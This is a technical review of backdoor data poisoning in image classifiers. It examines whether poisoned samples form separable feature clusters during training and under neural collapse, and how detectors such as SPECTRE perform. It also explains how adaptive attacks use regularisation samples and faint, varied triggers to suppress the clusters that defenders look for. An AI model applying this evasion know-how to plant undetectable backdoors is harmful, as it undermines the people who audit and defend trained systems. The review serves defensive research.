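Under the label-consistent attack, the poisoned samples began scattered among the clusters of clean samples and gradually merged into the target class. The early scatter makes sense because the perturbation obscures the natural content that would place the samples in their true class. Liu and colleagues think the samples later merged because the perturbation led the network to associate varied content with the target class.

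Their second explanation of the LC samples fits poorly with the first. They propose that the samples' I(X;T) ended below that of clean samples because the network came to rely on the patch and discarded the natural content. If so, there is little reason to expect the network to place the poisoned samples among clean images, which have no patch.

Other studies also give reason to doubt that the merger is a general rule. Huang and colleagues found LC samples in a separate cluster after ordinary training with labels, and CSC caught 99% of them in the first ten epochs. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, SPECTRE, a detector that uses robust statistics to find outliers, removed all of the LC samples and 0.2% of the clean ones. The merger may depend on the noise, the larger share of poisoned samples or the strength of the backdoor. Liu and colleagues chose their poisoning rates to make the attacks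 similarly successful but do not list the success rates.

### Separation scores in trained networks

Two studies put numbers on the separation after training. Both used the silhouette score, which compares a, a sample's average distance to its own group, with b, its average distance to the other group:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A sample scores 0.5 if it is twice as far from the other group as from its own. The average over all samples is close to 1 when the two groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap.

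Qi and colleagues computed the score from the features of a ResNet-20. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) used a ResNet-18 and computed the score on t-SNE maps, so the distortions of t-SNE affect their scores. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, where a poisoning rate of 0.3% is 150 images. Adap-Patch is a patch-based counterpart of Adap-Blend.

| Attack | Qi and colleagues, 150 images | Tajalli and colleagues, 0.3% | Tajalli and colleagues, 5% |
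|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Blend | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| WaNet | – | 0.38 (at 2%) | 0.38 |
| Label-consistent | 0.40 | – | – |
| Adap-Patch | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

These scores are only indirect evidence that poisoned samples separate early under BadNets and Blend, because they describe finished networks. Blend scores lower than BadNets in every column, which is unexpected because Liu and colleagues' plots show a compact, detached cluster for Blend and sub-clusters for BadNets. At 150 images, Blend had the weakest separation of the six existing attacks that Qi and colleagues tried. SPECTRE still found 96% of the Blend samples, so a good detector can isolate a cluster almost completely even when its silhouette score is modest.

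Tajalli and colleagues found that WaNet's poisoned samples split into subgroups by original class. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' view that WaNet samples retain much of their natural content, and it may explain why the WaNet cluster looked loose. The split also lowers the silhouette score, because a poisoned sample can be far from those of other original classes even if it is well away from the clean samples.

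The gap Δ has the same weakness. Suppose the clean samples are centred on (0, 0) and the poisoned ones form two equal subgroups around (3, 4) and (3, −4). Each subgroup is 5 units from the clean centre, but the mean of all the poisoned samples is at (3, 0), which is only 3 units away and has no samples near it. Tracking a separate gap for each source class would therefore be safer for BadNets and WaNet.

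Tajalli and colleagues propose a score along these lines, the class-specific Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI). For each source class, it adds the average radius of the poisoned subgroup to that of the clean target-class samples and divides the sum by the distance between the two centres. A higher value means more overlap. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the index is 0.64 for WaNet and 0.74 for Blend, so by this measure WaNet's poisoned samples are more separated from the clean ones than Blend's are. The silhouette score ranks the two attacks the other way round.

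### Fewer poisoned samples

Liu and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 runs with 1% of the data poisoned instead of 10%, and for LC with 10% of the target class poisoned instead of 25%. Under all four attacks, the target class as a whole then ended up with almost the same I(X;T) as the other classes.

Much of this follows from arithmetic. If the poisoned share is ε, and the poisoned and clean samples have information I_p and I_c when measured separately, the information for the mixed class is

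ε·I_p + (1 − ε)·I_c + I(B;T)

The last term is the information the features carry about B, which is whether a sample is poisoned or clean. Suppose I_p is 4 nats and I_c is 3. With 47% of the class poisoned, the first two terms add up to 3.47 nats. With 8% poisoned, they add up to 3.08, close to the clean value, even though I_p and I_c haven't changed. The maximum of the last term also falls, from 0.69 nats to 0.29.

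The I(X;T) of the poisoned samples also changed, dropping quickly to almost zero under Blend and WaNet. In the WaNet runs at 10%, the samples had kept markedly more information about their original content. Liu and colleagues suggest that a subtle trigger contributes too little to survive compression when it is rare. But a value near zero means that the samples have become nearly identical under the noise, as one would expect if the network represented the trigger and little else.

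Under BadNets and LC, I(T;Y_pred) fell for the poisoned samples. Liu and colleagues infer that the network had too few examples to link the varied original content with the target class. They show no feature plots for the lower rate of 1%, so it is unknown whether the four courses look the same there.

Tajalli and colleagues' silhouette scores allow a partial comparison of attacks in finished networks. On CIFAR-10, the scores for BadNets and Blend both fell when the poisoning rate went from 5% to 0.3%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection with more classes, both rose, from 0.30 to 0.46 for BadNets and from 0.34 to 0.42 for Blend. The relative size of the groups complicates the comparison. With 150 poisoned samples and about 5,000 clean ones, clean samples make up 97% of the average, so the score is a poor measure of how tightly the poisoned samples cluster.

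### How well the evidence supports the courses

The information curves and the t-SNE plots both give evidence of how compact the poisoned cluster is, but only the plots show its distance from the clean samples. Blend's tight island on the plot and its I(X;T) near zero are independent signs that its cluster is compact. The sub-clusters of BadNets also fit its high I(X;T). Early separation, late separation and merger are all claims about distance, so they rest on the plots alone. An apparent merger from one plot to the next may be only a change of layout, and Liu and colleagues do not report the gap or the spread, which would settle whether the groups merged.

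The plots are also limited to CIFAR-10, while the information curves were measured on SVHN too and had similar shapes there. On VGG16, however, the I(X;T) of BadNets samples was harder to distinguish from that of clean samples, and I(T;Y_pred) under Blend and WaNet stayed higher than in the ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues think that VGG16 is worse at separating the trigger from the natural content. If so, the four courses may partly reflect the architecture.

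A network trained with noise in every block also has to make its features robust to that noise, for example by spacing out the groups it needs to distinguish and ignoring small differences within them. This could make a compact cluster tighter than in an ordinary network, or delay a cluster that depends on a faint signal. When Liu and colleagues halved the noise from 0.4 to 0.2, the information curves kept their shape and moved upwards, as the formula for one direction predicts. A spread of 1 carries 0.99 nats at 0.4 and 1.63 nats at 0.2. This suggests that the shape of the curves doesn't depend on the exact noise level, but it doesn't show what the features would look like without noise, and the plots come from the runs at 0.4.

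It is also unclear whether the last epoch lies in the terminal phase, because Liu and colleagues do not report training error. They mention test accuracy above 90% for the noisy ResNet-18, but cite an observed accuracy of 80% in a check on a Blend run. The noise acts much like dropout, a common way to limit overfitting, and could keep the network from fitting every sample even after 120 epochs. A cluster that is still separate in the last epoch could therefore merge later.

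### Why BadNets scores as stealthy

Liu and colleagues derived a "stealth score" from the information curves. At several epochs, they measured I(X;T) and I(T;Y_pred) for the target class's clean samples, its poisoned samples and the class as a whole, then calculated how far each value was from the average of the other classes. The score is the mean of these differences, and a lower score means a stealthier attack. BadNets had the lowest score on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%, so they described it as seamlessly integrated into the model. But their plots show the BadNets poisoned samples in a distinct cluster throughout training.

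| Attack (CIFAR-10, 10%; LC 25% of target class) | Deviation in I(X;T) | Deviation in I(T;Y_pred) | Stealth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| WaNet | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Blend | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Label-consistent | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The contradiction is only apparent, because the score compares amounts of information, which do not depend on where a group is. If every poisoned sample moved 100 units in the same direction, the distances between them would stay the same, and so would the group's I(X;T). The move would change only the mixed class's figure, through the term I(B;T), which can never exceed 0.69 nats. Once the two groups are far enough apart to be distinguished despite the noise, moving them further apart does not increase this term.

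BadNets samples keep a rich internal structure, so they carry roughly as much information as a clean class, but in a different part of the feature space. Blend samples are so alike that they carry much less. The score counts a shortfall of information and an excess equally, and BadNets and Blend have the same deviation in I(X;T). BadNets scores better than Blend only because of I(T;Y_pred), which is doubtful as a measure of confidence.

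Its lead isn't stable either. LC has a lower score than BadNets on SVHN (0.49 against 0.53) and in the CIFAR-10 runs with fewer poisoned samples (0.46 against 0.48), although these comparisons are only rough because LC uses a different poisoning rate. Adap-Blend is a more informative comparison, because the stealth score ranks it well behind BadNets even though, by silhouette score, it hides its cluster far better in both studies that measured it. A defender who clusters features can easily detect BadNets, regardless of its stealth score.

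### Poisoning designed to suppress the cluster

Qi and colleagues considered two reasons why a cluster might form. The network may learn to respond so strongly to the trigger that this response outweighs everything else in the features, moving a patched cat from "cat" to "airplane". Or it may learn the trigger as a separate shortcut that doesn't involve the natural content, in which case it doesn't need to give the poisoned samples and the clean airplanes similar features.

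Their attacks counter both with regularisation samples, which carry the trigger but keep their true label. The training set might contain one triggered cat labelled "airplane" and another labelled "cat". If the network responded strongly to the trigger alone, it would misclassify the second cat. To fit both labels, it has to combine the trigger with details of the individual images, which ties the poisoned samples more closely to natural content.

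Adap-Blend uses one regularisation sample for every poisoned sample. Adap-Patch uses two, because patches tend to produce a stronger cluster. It gives each training image one of four faint patches, and at test time the attacker applies two of the patches at full opacity. Varying the trigger between samples is meant to scatter them in the feature space, and the stronger trigger at test time makes up for the weaker association the network has learned.

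The number of regularisation samples had a large effect. Qi and colleagues kept 150 poisoned samples and varied the rest of the Adap-Blend recipe:

| Regularisation samples | Poisoned samples found by SPECTRE | Attack success rate before defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 89% |
| 100 | 37% | 84% |
| 150 | 7% | 77% |
| 200 | 0% | 74% |
| 450 | 0% | 57% |

The varied and weakened triggers also mattered. With regularisation samples but an ordinary Blend trigger, SPECTRE found 28% of the poisoned samples and the attack success rate was only 52%. Using fewer poisoned samples did not have the same effect, since SPECTRE still found 84% of ordinary Blend samples when there were only 50.

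The suppression is incomplete. Qi and colleagues fitted the best linear boundary between the two groups, knowing which samples were poisoned. The groups lay much closer together than under ordinary attacks but still differed. A defender doesn't have that knowledge and might not find the boundary. Suppression also depends on a low poisoning rate. As the number of poisoned samples rose towards 1,000, the detectors began to work again. Qi and colleagues attributed this to the trigger becoming too regular a pattern for the network to ignore.

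Tajalli and colleagues' results also suggest that a backdoor can work with hardly any visible cluster. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Adap-Patch had an attack success rate of 92% and a silhouette score of 0.05. When they raised the poisoning rate to 5%, the silhouette score rose to 0.25, but the attack success rate fell to 30%. Although they warn that a low separation score can simply mean that the backdoor failed, that doesn't explain the low score at the 0.3% rate, where the attack usually succeeded.

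All of these measurements come from finished networks, so they don't show whether the adaptive attacks prevent the cluster from forming or only dissolve it by the end of training. CSC caught 85% of Adap-Blend samples using features from the first ten epochs, so the cluster may exist for a while. A higher poisoning rate in CSC's runs could also explain that result.

### Separation in other layers

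The results so far concern the last hidden layer. Hou and colleagues also used t-SNE plots to compare layers at different depths of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They included all-to-all attacks, in which triggered images of each class are given the label of the next class, so a triggered cat might be labeled "deer". Under all-to-all BadNets, poisoned and clean samples were clearly separate in shallow and middle layers, such as the sixth and the tenth, but the separation faded in deeper layers. Under all-to-all WaNet, there was little separation in most layers.

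The separation may fade with depth because, in an all-to-all attack, the network has to combine the trigger with the image's original class to get the label. A middle layer might represent "cat" and "patch" separately. By the last layers, only the answer "deer" matters, and the network can give a patched cat much the same features as a clean deer. Having to combine the trigger and the class would also make the backdoor slower to learn. In Hou and colleagues' runs, the success rates of the all-to-all attacks were still below the accuracy on clean images during the first ten epochs, while those of the ordinary versions of BadNets and WaNet rose quickly towards 100%.

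The plots are weaker evidence about the poisoned cluster within a single target class. Each shows 2,000 random training samples from all classes at a poisoning rate of 10%, so it contains about 200 poisoned samples spread over ten labels, or about 20 per label. In deep layers, where the network separates the classes, the 20 poisoned samples with a given label would lie near that class and far from the other poisoned samples. The plot would then look mixed even if the poisoned samples still formed a small separate cluster within each class. Checking for such clusters would require comparing the poisoned and clean samples label by label.

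Tasks without classes raise a similar difficulty. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* applies activation clustering to a speech model that estimates a speaker's age. The attacker's target age is 25, and the paper treats everyone aged 18 to 32 as a substitute target class. Whether a cluster appears may then depend on how wide a range the researcher chooses.

Hou and colleagues' detector takes the most unusual value from each feature map in every hidden layer, then drops the last few layers one at a time until the clean samples form a single group. The first layers it drops are those where class identity dominates, including the penultimate layer, whose features most studies of the cluster record. If the separation between poisoned and clean samples fades there during training, a researcher who saves only those features can't tell whether the network has stopped representing the trigger or still represents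 it several layers earlier.

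## Does neural collapse pull poisoned samples into the target-class mean?

Complete neural collapse would move every poisoned training sample to the target-class mean, leaving no gap between the poisoned and clean samples. Real training only approaches this state. NC1, the usual measure of progress toward collapse, can fall almost to zero while the poisoned samples still form a distinct cluster. Published measurements suggest that backdoors disturb neural collapse on some datasets. However, these measurements average over all the samples in a class, so they can't show whether the cluster has merged with the clean samples.

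### The four properties

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 models of three types (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image collections. They continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training set, up to epoch 350 on all the collections except ImageNet. As training went on, the penultimate features and the final layer moved towards a simple arrangement with four properties:

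- NC1: the features of each class contract to the class mean.
- NC2: the class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and form equal angles that are as wide as possible. This arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF.
- NC3: the final layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean, and the two sets of vectors match up to a change of scale.
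- NC4: the network assigns an input to the class with the nearest mean.

In a simplex ETF with C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means is −1/(C − 1). The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, with angles of 120° at its centre, and the means of four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the angle is about 96°.

Papyan and colleagues proved that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, NC3 and NC4 follow when the final layer either minimizes squared error on those features or maximizes the margin. The question about the poisoned cluster mainly concerns NC1, because NC2 and NC3 describe only class means and weights, not how samples are distributed within a class.

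NC1 compares the variation within classes with the variation between them. If h is a sample's feature vector, μ_c the mean of its class and μ_G the average of all class means, the two covariance matrices are

Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over all samples

Σ_B = average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over all classes

and the measure is

NC1 = tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

Here tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, and † marks the pseudo-inverse. Σ_B has no ordinary inverse, because C class means measured from their centre span at most C − 1 directions. The pseudo-inverse inverts Σ_B in those directions and is zero in the others.

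All of these experiments used unpoisoned datasets with classes of equal size, though the datasets included some natural labelling errors. Papyan and colleagues put the start of the terminal phase at a training accuracy of 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet, because mislabelled images sometimes kept a network from fitting all the training data. But such errors are scattered, whereas poisoned samples share a trigger, so we can't infer from these results how poisoned samples behave as a group.

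### Why complete collapse closes the gap

The mean of the target class lies on the line between the clean and the poisoned means. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, the class mean is ε‖Δ‖ away from the clean mean and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ away from the poisoned one. Averaging the squares of these distances, with the clean samples weighted by 1 − ε and the poisoned samples by ε, gives

(1 − ε)·ε²‖Δ‖² + ε·(1 − ε)²‖Δ‖² = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

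This is the term that spectral signatures rely on to find the cluster. Adding the variance inside each group gives the total variance of the target class:

V_target = (1 − ε)·V_clean + ε·V_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

None of the three terms can be negative, so if V_target is zero, as complete collapse requires, all three must be zero. A class with any poisoned samples then has no gap.

If collapse is incomplete, the same equation only gives an upper limit on the gap, √(V_target / (ε(1 − ε))). Suppose that V_target has fallen to 1% of D², where D is the distance between two class means. The gap is then at most 0.20D if 47% of the class is poisoned, or 0.36D if 8% is. With 25 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, as in the Narcissus attack, the limit is 1.4D, so the poisoned samples could be further from the clean ones than another class is.

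Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* that most explanations of neural collapse rely on simplified models. One of these, the unconstrained features model, treats every training sample's feature vector as a free variable that the optimiser can place anywhere, regardless of the image. A patched cat and a clean airplane with the same label therefore have the same best position. Granziol (2026) uses this reasoning in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* to argue that collapse must draw dirty-label poisoned samples to the target mean along with everything else that has the target label.

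A real network has less freedom because it computes both feature vectors with the same weights. The trigger is a consistent difference between the two images, so the network has to cancel its effect on every feature to close the gap completely. The loss puts little pressure on the network to do this if the gap is perpendicular to the final layer's weight vectors, because such a gap doesn't change the scores. The pressure then has to come from elsewhere, such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the network's weights.

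### A low NC1 with a wide gap

In a hypothetical ten-class network where collapse is almost finished, the class means form a simplex ETF. All clean samples of a class have the same features, and all poisoned samples share a feature vector of their own. The only variation left within any class is the gap between clean and poisoned samples in the target class, which is half the distance D between two class means.

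The target class is one of ten, so the average variance within classes is ε(1 − ε)(D/2)²/10. The variance between classes is 0.45D², because each mean in a ten-class simplex ETF is √0.45·D from the centre. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance is therefore ε(1 − ε)/18. At 1% poisoning, where ε is about 8%, this is only 0.004. At 10% poisoning, where ε is about 47%, it is 0.014, which is close to the ratio's maximum for a gap of this length.

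These values are tiny even though the cluster is perfectly distinct. Each group has zero spread, so the standardised separation is infinite, and any cut between the two points separates every poisoned sample from every clean one.

NC1 can be even lower, depending on the direction of the gap. If the gap lies in the span of the class means, NC1 is ε(1 − ε)/20, slightly less than the variance ratio. If the gap is perpendicular to all the class means, the pseudo-inverse multiplies it by zero, so it adds nothing to NC1.

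A more natural assumption is that the gap is perpendicular to the means of the clean samples, in which case NC1 reflects it slightly. The poisoned samples shift the target-class mean away from the clean mean by εΔ, which tilts the subspace spanned by the class means slightly towards the gap. For small ε, the resulting NC1 grows only as ε³.

| Poisoning of CIFAR-10 | Poisoned share ε | Variance ratio | NC1, gap within the span of the class means | NC1, gap perpendicular to the clean means |
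|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of each other class | 8.3% | 0.0042 | 0.0038 | 0.00001 |
| 10% of each other class | 47.4% | 0.0139 | 0.0125 | 0.0010 |

A perpendicular gap is plausible because most feature directions in a network like the ResNet-20 don't affect its output, and under NC3 these directions are perpendicular to the class means. A difference that doesn't affect the output therefore has little effect on NC1 either.

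NC4 doesn't reveal the cluster in this example either. Suppose the gap points straight at the mean of another class, so that the poisoned samples lie halfway between that mean and the clean target samples. The target-class mean includes the poisoned samples, which shifts it closer to them than the other class mean is, so the nearest-mean rule still assigns them to the target class, as the network does. If the gap is perpendicular, the rule agrees with the network however long the gap is.

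### How far ordinary training gets

In the example, everything except the gap had already collapsed, but in real networks the leftover variation in the clean samples is usually larger than anything the gap would add. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (*Topological Neural Collapse*, 2026) trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on clean CIFAR-10 images for 300 epochs. Averaged over ten runs, NC1 in the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 to 0.034. At 1% poisoning, a gap of half the class distance would add only about a ninth of that final value, even if the gap lay entirely within the span of the class means.

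Zhao and colleagues found that the collapse metrics typically level off at small positive values, because training is finite and the learning rate shrinks. They note that there is no rigorous criterion for whether collapse has occurred. When they trained a small ResNet on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, NC1 ended at 0.05 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and at 0.20 with AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. In both cases, NC1 fell by at least 97% from its starting value.

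The optimisers differ more in the other properties. Centred class means add up to zero, so the final layer's weight vectors must too if NC2 and NC3 hold. Zhao and colleagues used the size of this sum of weight vectors as a test. It fell nearly to zero under SGD but ended above its starting value under AdamW. Across almost 3,900 planned runs on three datasets, they also found that networks needed weight decay to show collapse within a practical training time.

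Zero training error and training loss are therefore both poor guides to how much a class has contracted. Two of Zhao and colleagues' runs differed only in momentum, which carries part of each weight update into the next. They reached almost the same training loss but clearly different collapse metrics. A small difference in NC1 between a clean and a backdoored network is meaningful only if both were trained with identical settings and the comparison was repeated several times.

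NC1 also measures only one kind of variation. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found that another measure of variability within classes rose while NC1 fell. They split each class randomly in half, computed the correlations between the layer's units in each half, and compared the two sets of correlations. On CIFAR-10, the difference between halves of the same class grew from 3% to 63% of the difference between classes. Part of the effect came from units that had stopped responding to whole classes, but most of it remained when they excluded the most affected units. The result is preliminary and involves no poisoned data, but it fits the possibility that some structure survives inside a collapsed class.

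### Collapse metrics in backdoored networks

In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024, revised December 2025), Gu, Javidi and colleagues measured all four properties in networks with and without a backdoor. They expected neural collapse and backdoors to conflict, because neural collapse treats all classes alike, whereas a backdoor sends any image with the trigger to one class.

Their attack adds the trigger to a fixed share of the images from every other class and moves them into the target class. They trained the networks for 350 epochs. Training error reached zero at about epoch 120, so roughly the last 230 epochs belong to the terminal phase. In the table, lower values mean stronger collapse. The two NC2 rows give the standard deviation of the vector lengths divided by their average.

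| Metric | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 1% | CIFAR-100, 5% | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, 5% | GTSRB, 10% | GTSRB, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 | 0.892 | 0.917 | 0.883 | 0.157 | 1.35 | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| NC2, lengths of class means | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.191 | 0.178 |
| NC2, lengths of weight vectors | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.053 | 0.180 | 0.217 | 0.258 | 0.280 |
| NC3 | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.142 | 0.175 | 0.212 | 0.238 |
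| NC4 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.069 | 0.168 |

On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, NC1 rises steeply with the poisoning rate, reaching 32 times the clean value at a poisoning rate of 20%. On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in NC1 between clean and backdoored networks.

They write that collapse was significantly weaker by this metric on both CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, but the CIFAR-100 values don't seem to support this. At 1% poisoning, NC1 is 3% higher than in the clean network, and at 5% poisoning it is 1% lower. The values have no error bars, and the change of sign makes the difference look like chance. Their broader claim that clean networks collapse at least as much as backdoored ones on every metric has a few other small exceptions, such as the lengths of the class means on GTSRB at 5% poisoning.

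The formula Gu and colleagues print for NC1 adds some uncertainty to their results. It has the transpose of Σ_B where Papyan and colleagues have the pseudo-inverse. This is probably a misprint, since the two symbols look similar. If they did use the transpose, NC1 would depend on the overall size of the features, and doubling every feature would multiply it by 16.

#### The NC1 values and the gap

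Assuming that they used the pseudo-inverse, we can calculate what a gap in the target class would add. If the class means form a simplex ETF and the gap lies within their span, its contribution to NC1 is

(2/C) · ε(1 − ε) · (‖Δ‖/D)²

On CIFAR-100, a gap of half the distance between class means would add about 0.001 at either poisoning rate. The measured differences, +0.025 and −0.009, are much larger, so the poisoned samples could have merged completely or stayed far apart without visibly affecting these values. The network was also not close to full collapse. Its NC1 was 0.89 when clean, while Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's networks reached 0.0013 on the same dataset, though with a different architecture and loss.

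For the gap alone to explain the rise in NC1 on GTSRB at 5% poisoning, it would have to be at least ten times as long as the distance between class means, whatever the poisoned share. At 20% poisoning, it would have to be at least 20 times as long. Such distances are implausible, so the extra variation must come largely from other classes or from directions in which the class means barely differ, where the pseudo-inverse magnifies variation.

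At 20% poisoning, most of the NC4 mismatch comes from classes other than the target. Gu and colleagues compute NC4 as the share of samples for which the network's answer differs from that of the nearest-mean rule, averaged over the classes with equal weight. The target class is one of 43, so it can contribute at most 1/43, or 0.023. That could explain all of the 0.017 measured at 5% poisoning. At 20%, NC4 is 0.168, so at least 0.145 must come from the other 42 classes, which contain only clean samples. On average, about 15% or more of the samples in those classes lay closer to the mean of another class than to the mean of their own.

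On GTSRB, heavy poisoning seems to have disturbed the features of clean samples throughout the network, but this has little to do with whether the poisoned samples merged into the target class. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-mean rule agreed with the network on every sample, with or without a backdoor. The ten-class example shows that this can happen even when poisoned samples lie far from the target-class mean.

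#### The shorter mean of the target class

Gu and colleagues' clearest results concern the norms of the class means and weight vectors. On CIFAR-10, both sets of norms were more uneven in the backdoored networks than in the clean one, and the unevenness grew with the poisoning rate. This was because, in both sets, the target class consistently had a smaller norm than the other classes.

The weight vectors also became more uneven in length on CIFAR-100, with the metric rising from 0.009 to 0.053. If this came entirely from the target class, its weight vector would be about half longer or shorter than the other 99. So one class out of a hundred can change a lot without changing the average metrics much.

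An unmerged cluster could explain the shorter mean. Suppose every poisoned sample on CIFAR-10 has moved only 80% of the way from the mean of its original class to the clean target mean. These samples come from all nine other classes, whose means lie on the far side of the centre, so together they pull the target-class mean inwards. This shortens the mean by about 9% when the poisoned share is 47%, and by less than 2% when it is 8%. The effect grows with the poisoning rate, as Gu and colleagues observed.

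Class size is another possible cause, because the attack enlarges the target class and shrinks the others, while the clean network had classes of equal size. A clean network trained with the same unequal class sizes would show how much of the difference is due to the imbalance, but Gu and colleagues report no such control.

The imbalance is even greater on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, poisoning 1% of the other 99 classes adds 495 images to the target class and raises ε to 50%. At 5%, ε is 83%, so the class mean is much nearer to the poisoned samples than to the clean ones. If the class contracts, the clean samples have to move much farther than the poisoned ones.

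Gu and colleagues conclude that backdoors and neural collapse are incompatible, but another of their experiments suggests the conflict is limited. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% BadNets poisoning while holding the final layer's weights fixed as a perfect simplex ETF. The attack still succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary backdoored network. So a backdoor doesn't need uneven weight vectors, even if it tends to produce them.

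#### The missing measurement

None of these metrics separates poisoned from clean samples. NC1 pools both groups within the target class and then averages that class with all the others. The length of the target-class mean depends on the positions of both groups.

The most informative measurement would be the share of the target class's variance that comes from the gap, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²/V_target, at each saved epoch. In the ten-class example, this share is 100%, even though NC1 is below 0.02. A fall in the share towards zero after epoch 120 would show that the poisoned samples were merging.

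### Distances to the target mean

Granziol's study comes closer to this measurement because it looks at triggered images separately. It uses features from a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned and class 0 as the target. When plotted along the two main directions of variation, triggered class 1 images are indistinguishable from clean ones by their pixels, but their penultimate-layer features concentrate towards the mean of class 0. A second plot shows the same shift for all nine non-target classes.

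An appendix gives the distances, which can't be read from the plots. The means of the nine clean non-target classes lie between 5.1 and 6.2 from the clean mean of class 0, the target, or 5.6 on average. Adding the trigger reduces these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8, or 1.4 on average, about a quarter of the clean distance.

Triggered images of class 0, the target class, lie 1.9 from the clean class 0 mean, further than triggered images of any other class. This offset can't be left over from another class's content, which suggests that the trigger itself shifts the features and causes at least part of the offset for the other classes too. Since these images had no false label, the measurements include more than poisoned training samples, and collapse of the training features need not bring every triggered image to the target mean.

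The appendix doesn't give the spread along the gap, which is needed to judge how distinct the triggered images are. It does give the spread over all feature directions combined, which is 2.2 for clean class 0 images and about 1.2 for a typical triggered group. If all of this variation lay along the gap, the standardised separation would be 0.8. If it were divided equally among ten directions, one of them along the gap, the separation would be about 2.5. The triggered images could therefore overlap heavily with the clean ones or form a fairly clear cluster.

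Granziol states that the study doesn't quantify how this deviation affects its theory. The theory concerns kernel ridge regression, a solvable model that stands in for very wide networks. It predicts that a backdoor leaves a trace in the curvature of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss bends as the input changes. For a common type of kernel, the strength of the trace is

(r²/ℓ⁴) · (change in output caused by the trigger)²

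where ℓ is the kernel's length scale and r is the distance between a triggered test input and the poisoned training samples. If r is much smaller than ℓ, the backdoor can work well and leave almost no trace.

However, r differs from the distance in the appendix. The theory needs triggered test inputs to lie close to the poisoned samples, and both could be far from the clean samples of the target class. The small spread of the triggered groups therefore supports a small r better than their closeness to the class 0 mean does. Granziol's term "spectrally undetectable" also refers only to this curvature, so a backdoor could fail to show up in the curvature and still form a cluster in the features that spectral signatures would find.

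The network in the plots was also far from complete collapse. If the other class means are about as far from one another as they are from class 0, the variance within the clean classes is about a third of the variance between classes. With 8% of the target class poisoned, a gap of 1.4 would add only about 0.001 to that ratio, so a researcher who tracked the ratio through training would not notice whether the gap closed.

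## Can poisoned and clean samples stay distinguishable inside a collapsed class?

Poisoned and clean samples can stay easy to tell apart however much their class contracts, as long as the spread within each group shrinks at least as fast as the gap between the groups. The closest controlled test gave each pair of ordinary classes a shared label instead of planting a trigger. In a ResNet, the two classes in each pair stayed separable long after training error had reached zero. Poisoned samples may behave differently, because there are usually fewer of them than clean samples and they may differ from clean samples only by a small pattern.

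### Absolute and standardised separation

Suppose that when the network reaches zero training error, the gap is 1 and the spread of each group along it is 0.2, so the standardised separation is 5. Assuming both groups are bell-shaped, the table shows two ways the gap could shrink to 0.01 by the end of training.

| | Gap | Spread | Standardised separation | Samples on the wrong side of a halfway cut |
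|---|---|---|---|---|
| At zero training error | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Later, if the spread keeps pace | 0.01 | 0.002 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Later, if the spread falls less | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 31% |

If the spread within each group shrinks in proportion to the gap between them, k-means still finds the two groups. It depends only on relative distances, so shrinking every feature a hundredfold doesn't change its result. The result of DBSCAN with a fixed radius does change, because a radius that suited the original features would then cover the whole class. CSC avoids this problem by running DBSCAN on a t-SNE map, which first rescales the distances.

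If the separation falls to 1, no clustering method can do well along this direction. The sum of two equally large bell curves has two peaks only when their centers are more than two standard deviations apart, so at a separation of 1 there is no valley between the groups.

A separation of 5s, where s is the spread, may also be too small if the poisoned share ε is small. Splitting the class at the gap lowers its variance by about 25ε(1 − ε)s², while cutting a single bell-shaped group in half lowers it by 0.64s². If 8% of the class is poisoned, splitting at the gap lowers the variance by 1.8s², so k-means isolates the poisoned samples. With 25 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, the reduction is 0.12s², and k-means lowers the variance more by cutting the clean samples in half.

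Uneven contraction can also hide the groups. Suppose the gap between them is 0.01 and the spread along it is 0.002, but the spread in another direction is still 0.01. If 8% of the class is poisoned, that other direction has almost nine times as much variance as the direction of the gap. Spectral signatures would pick the wrong direction, although a researcher who knew which samples were poisoned could still draw a nearly perfect boundary between the groups.

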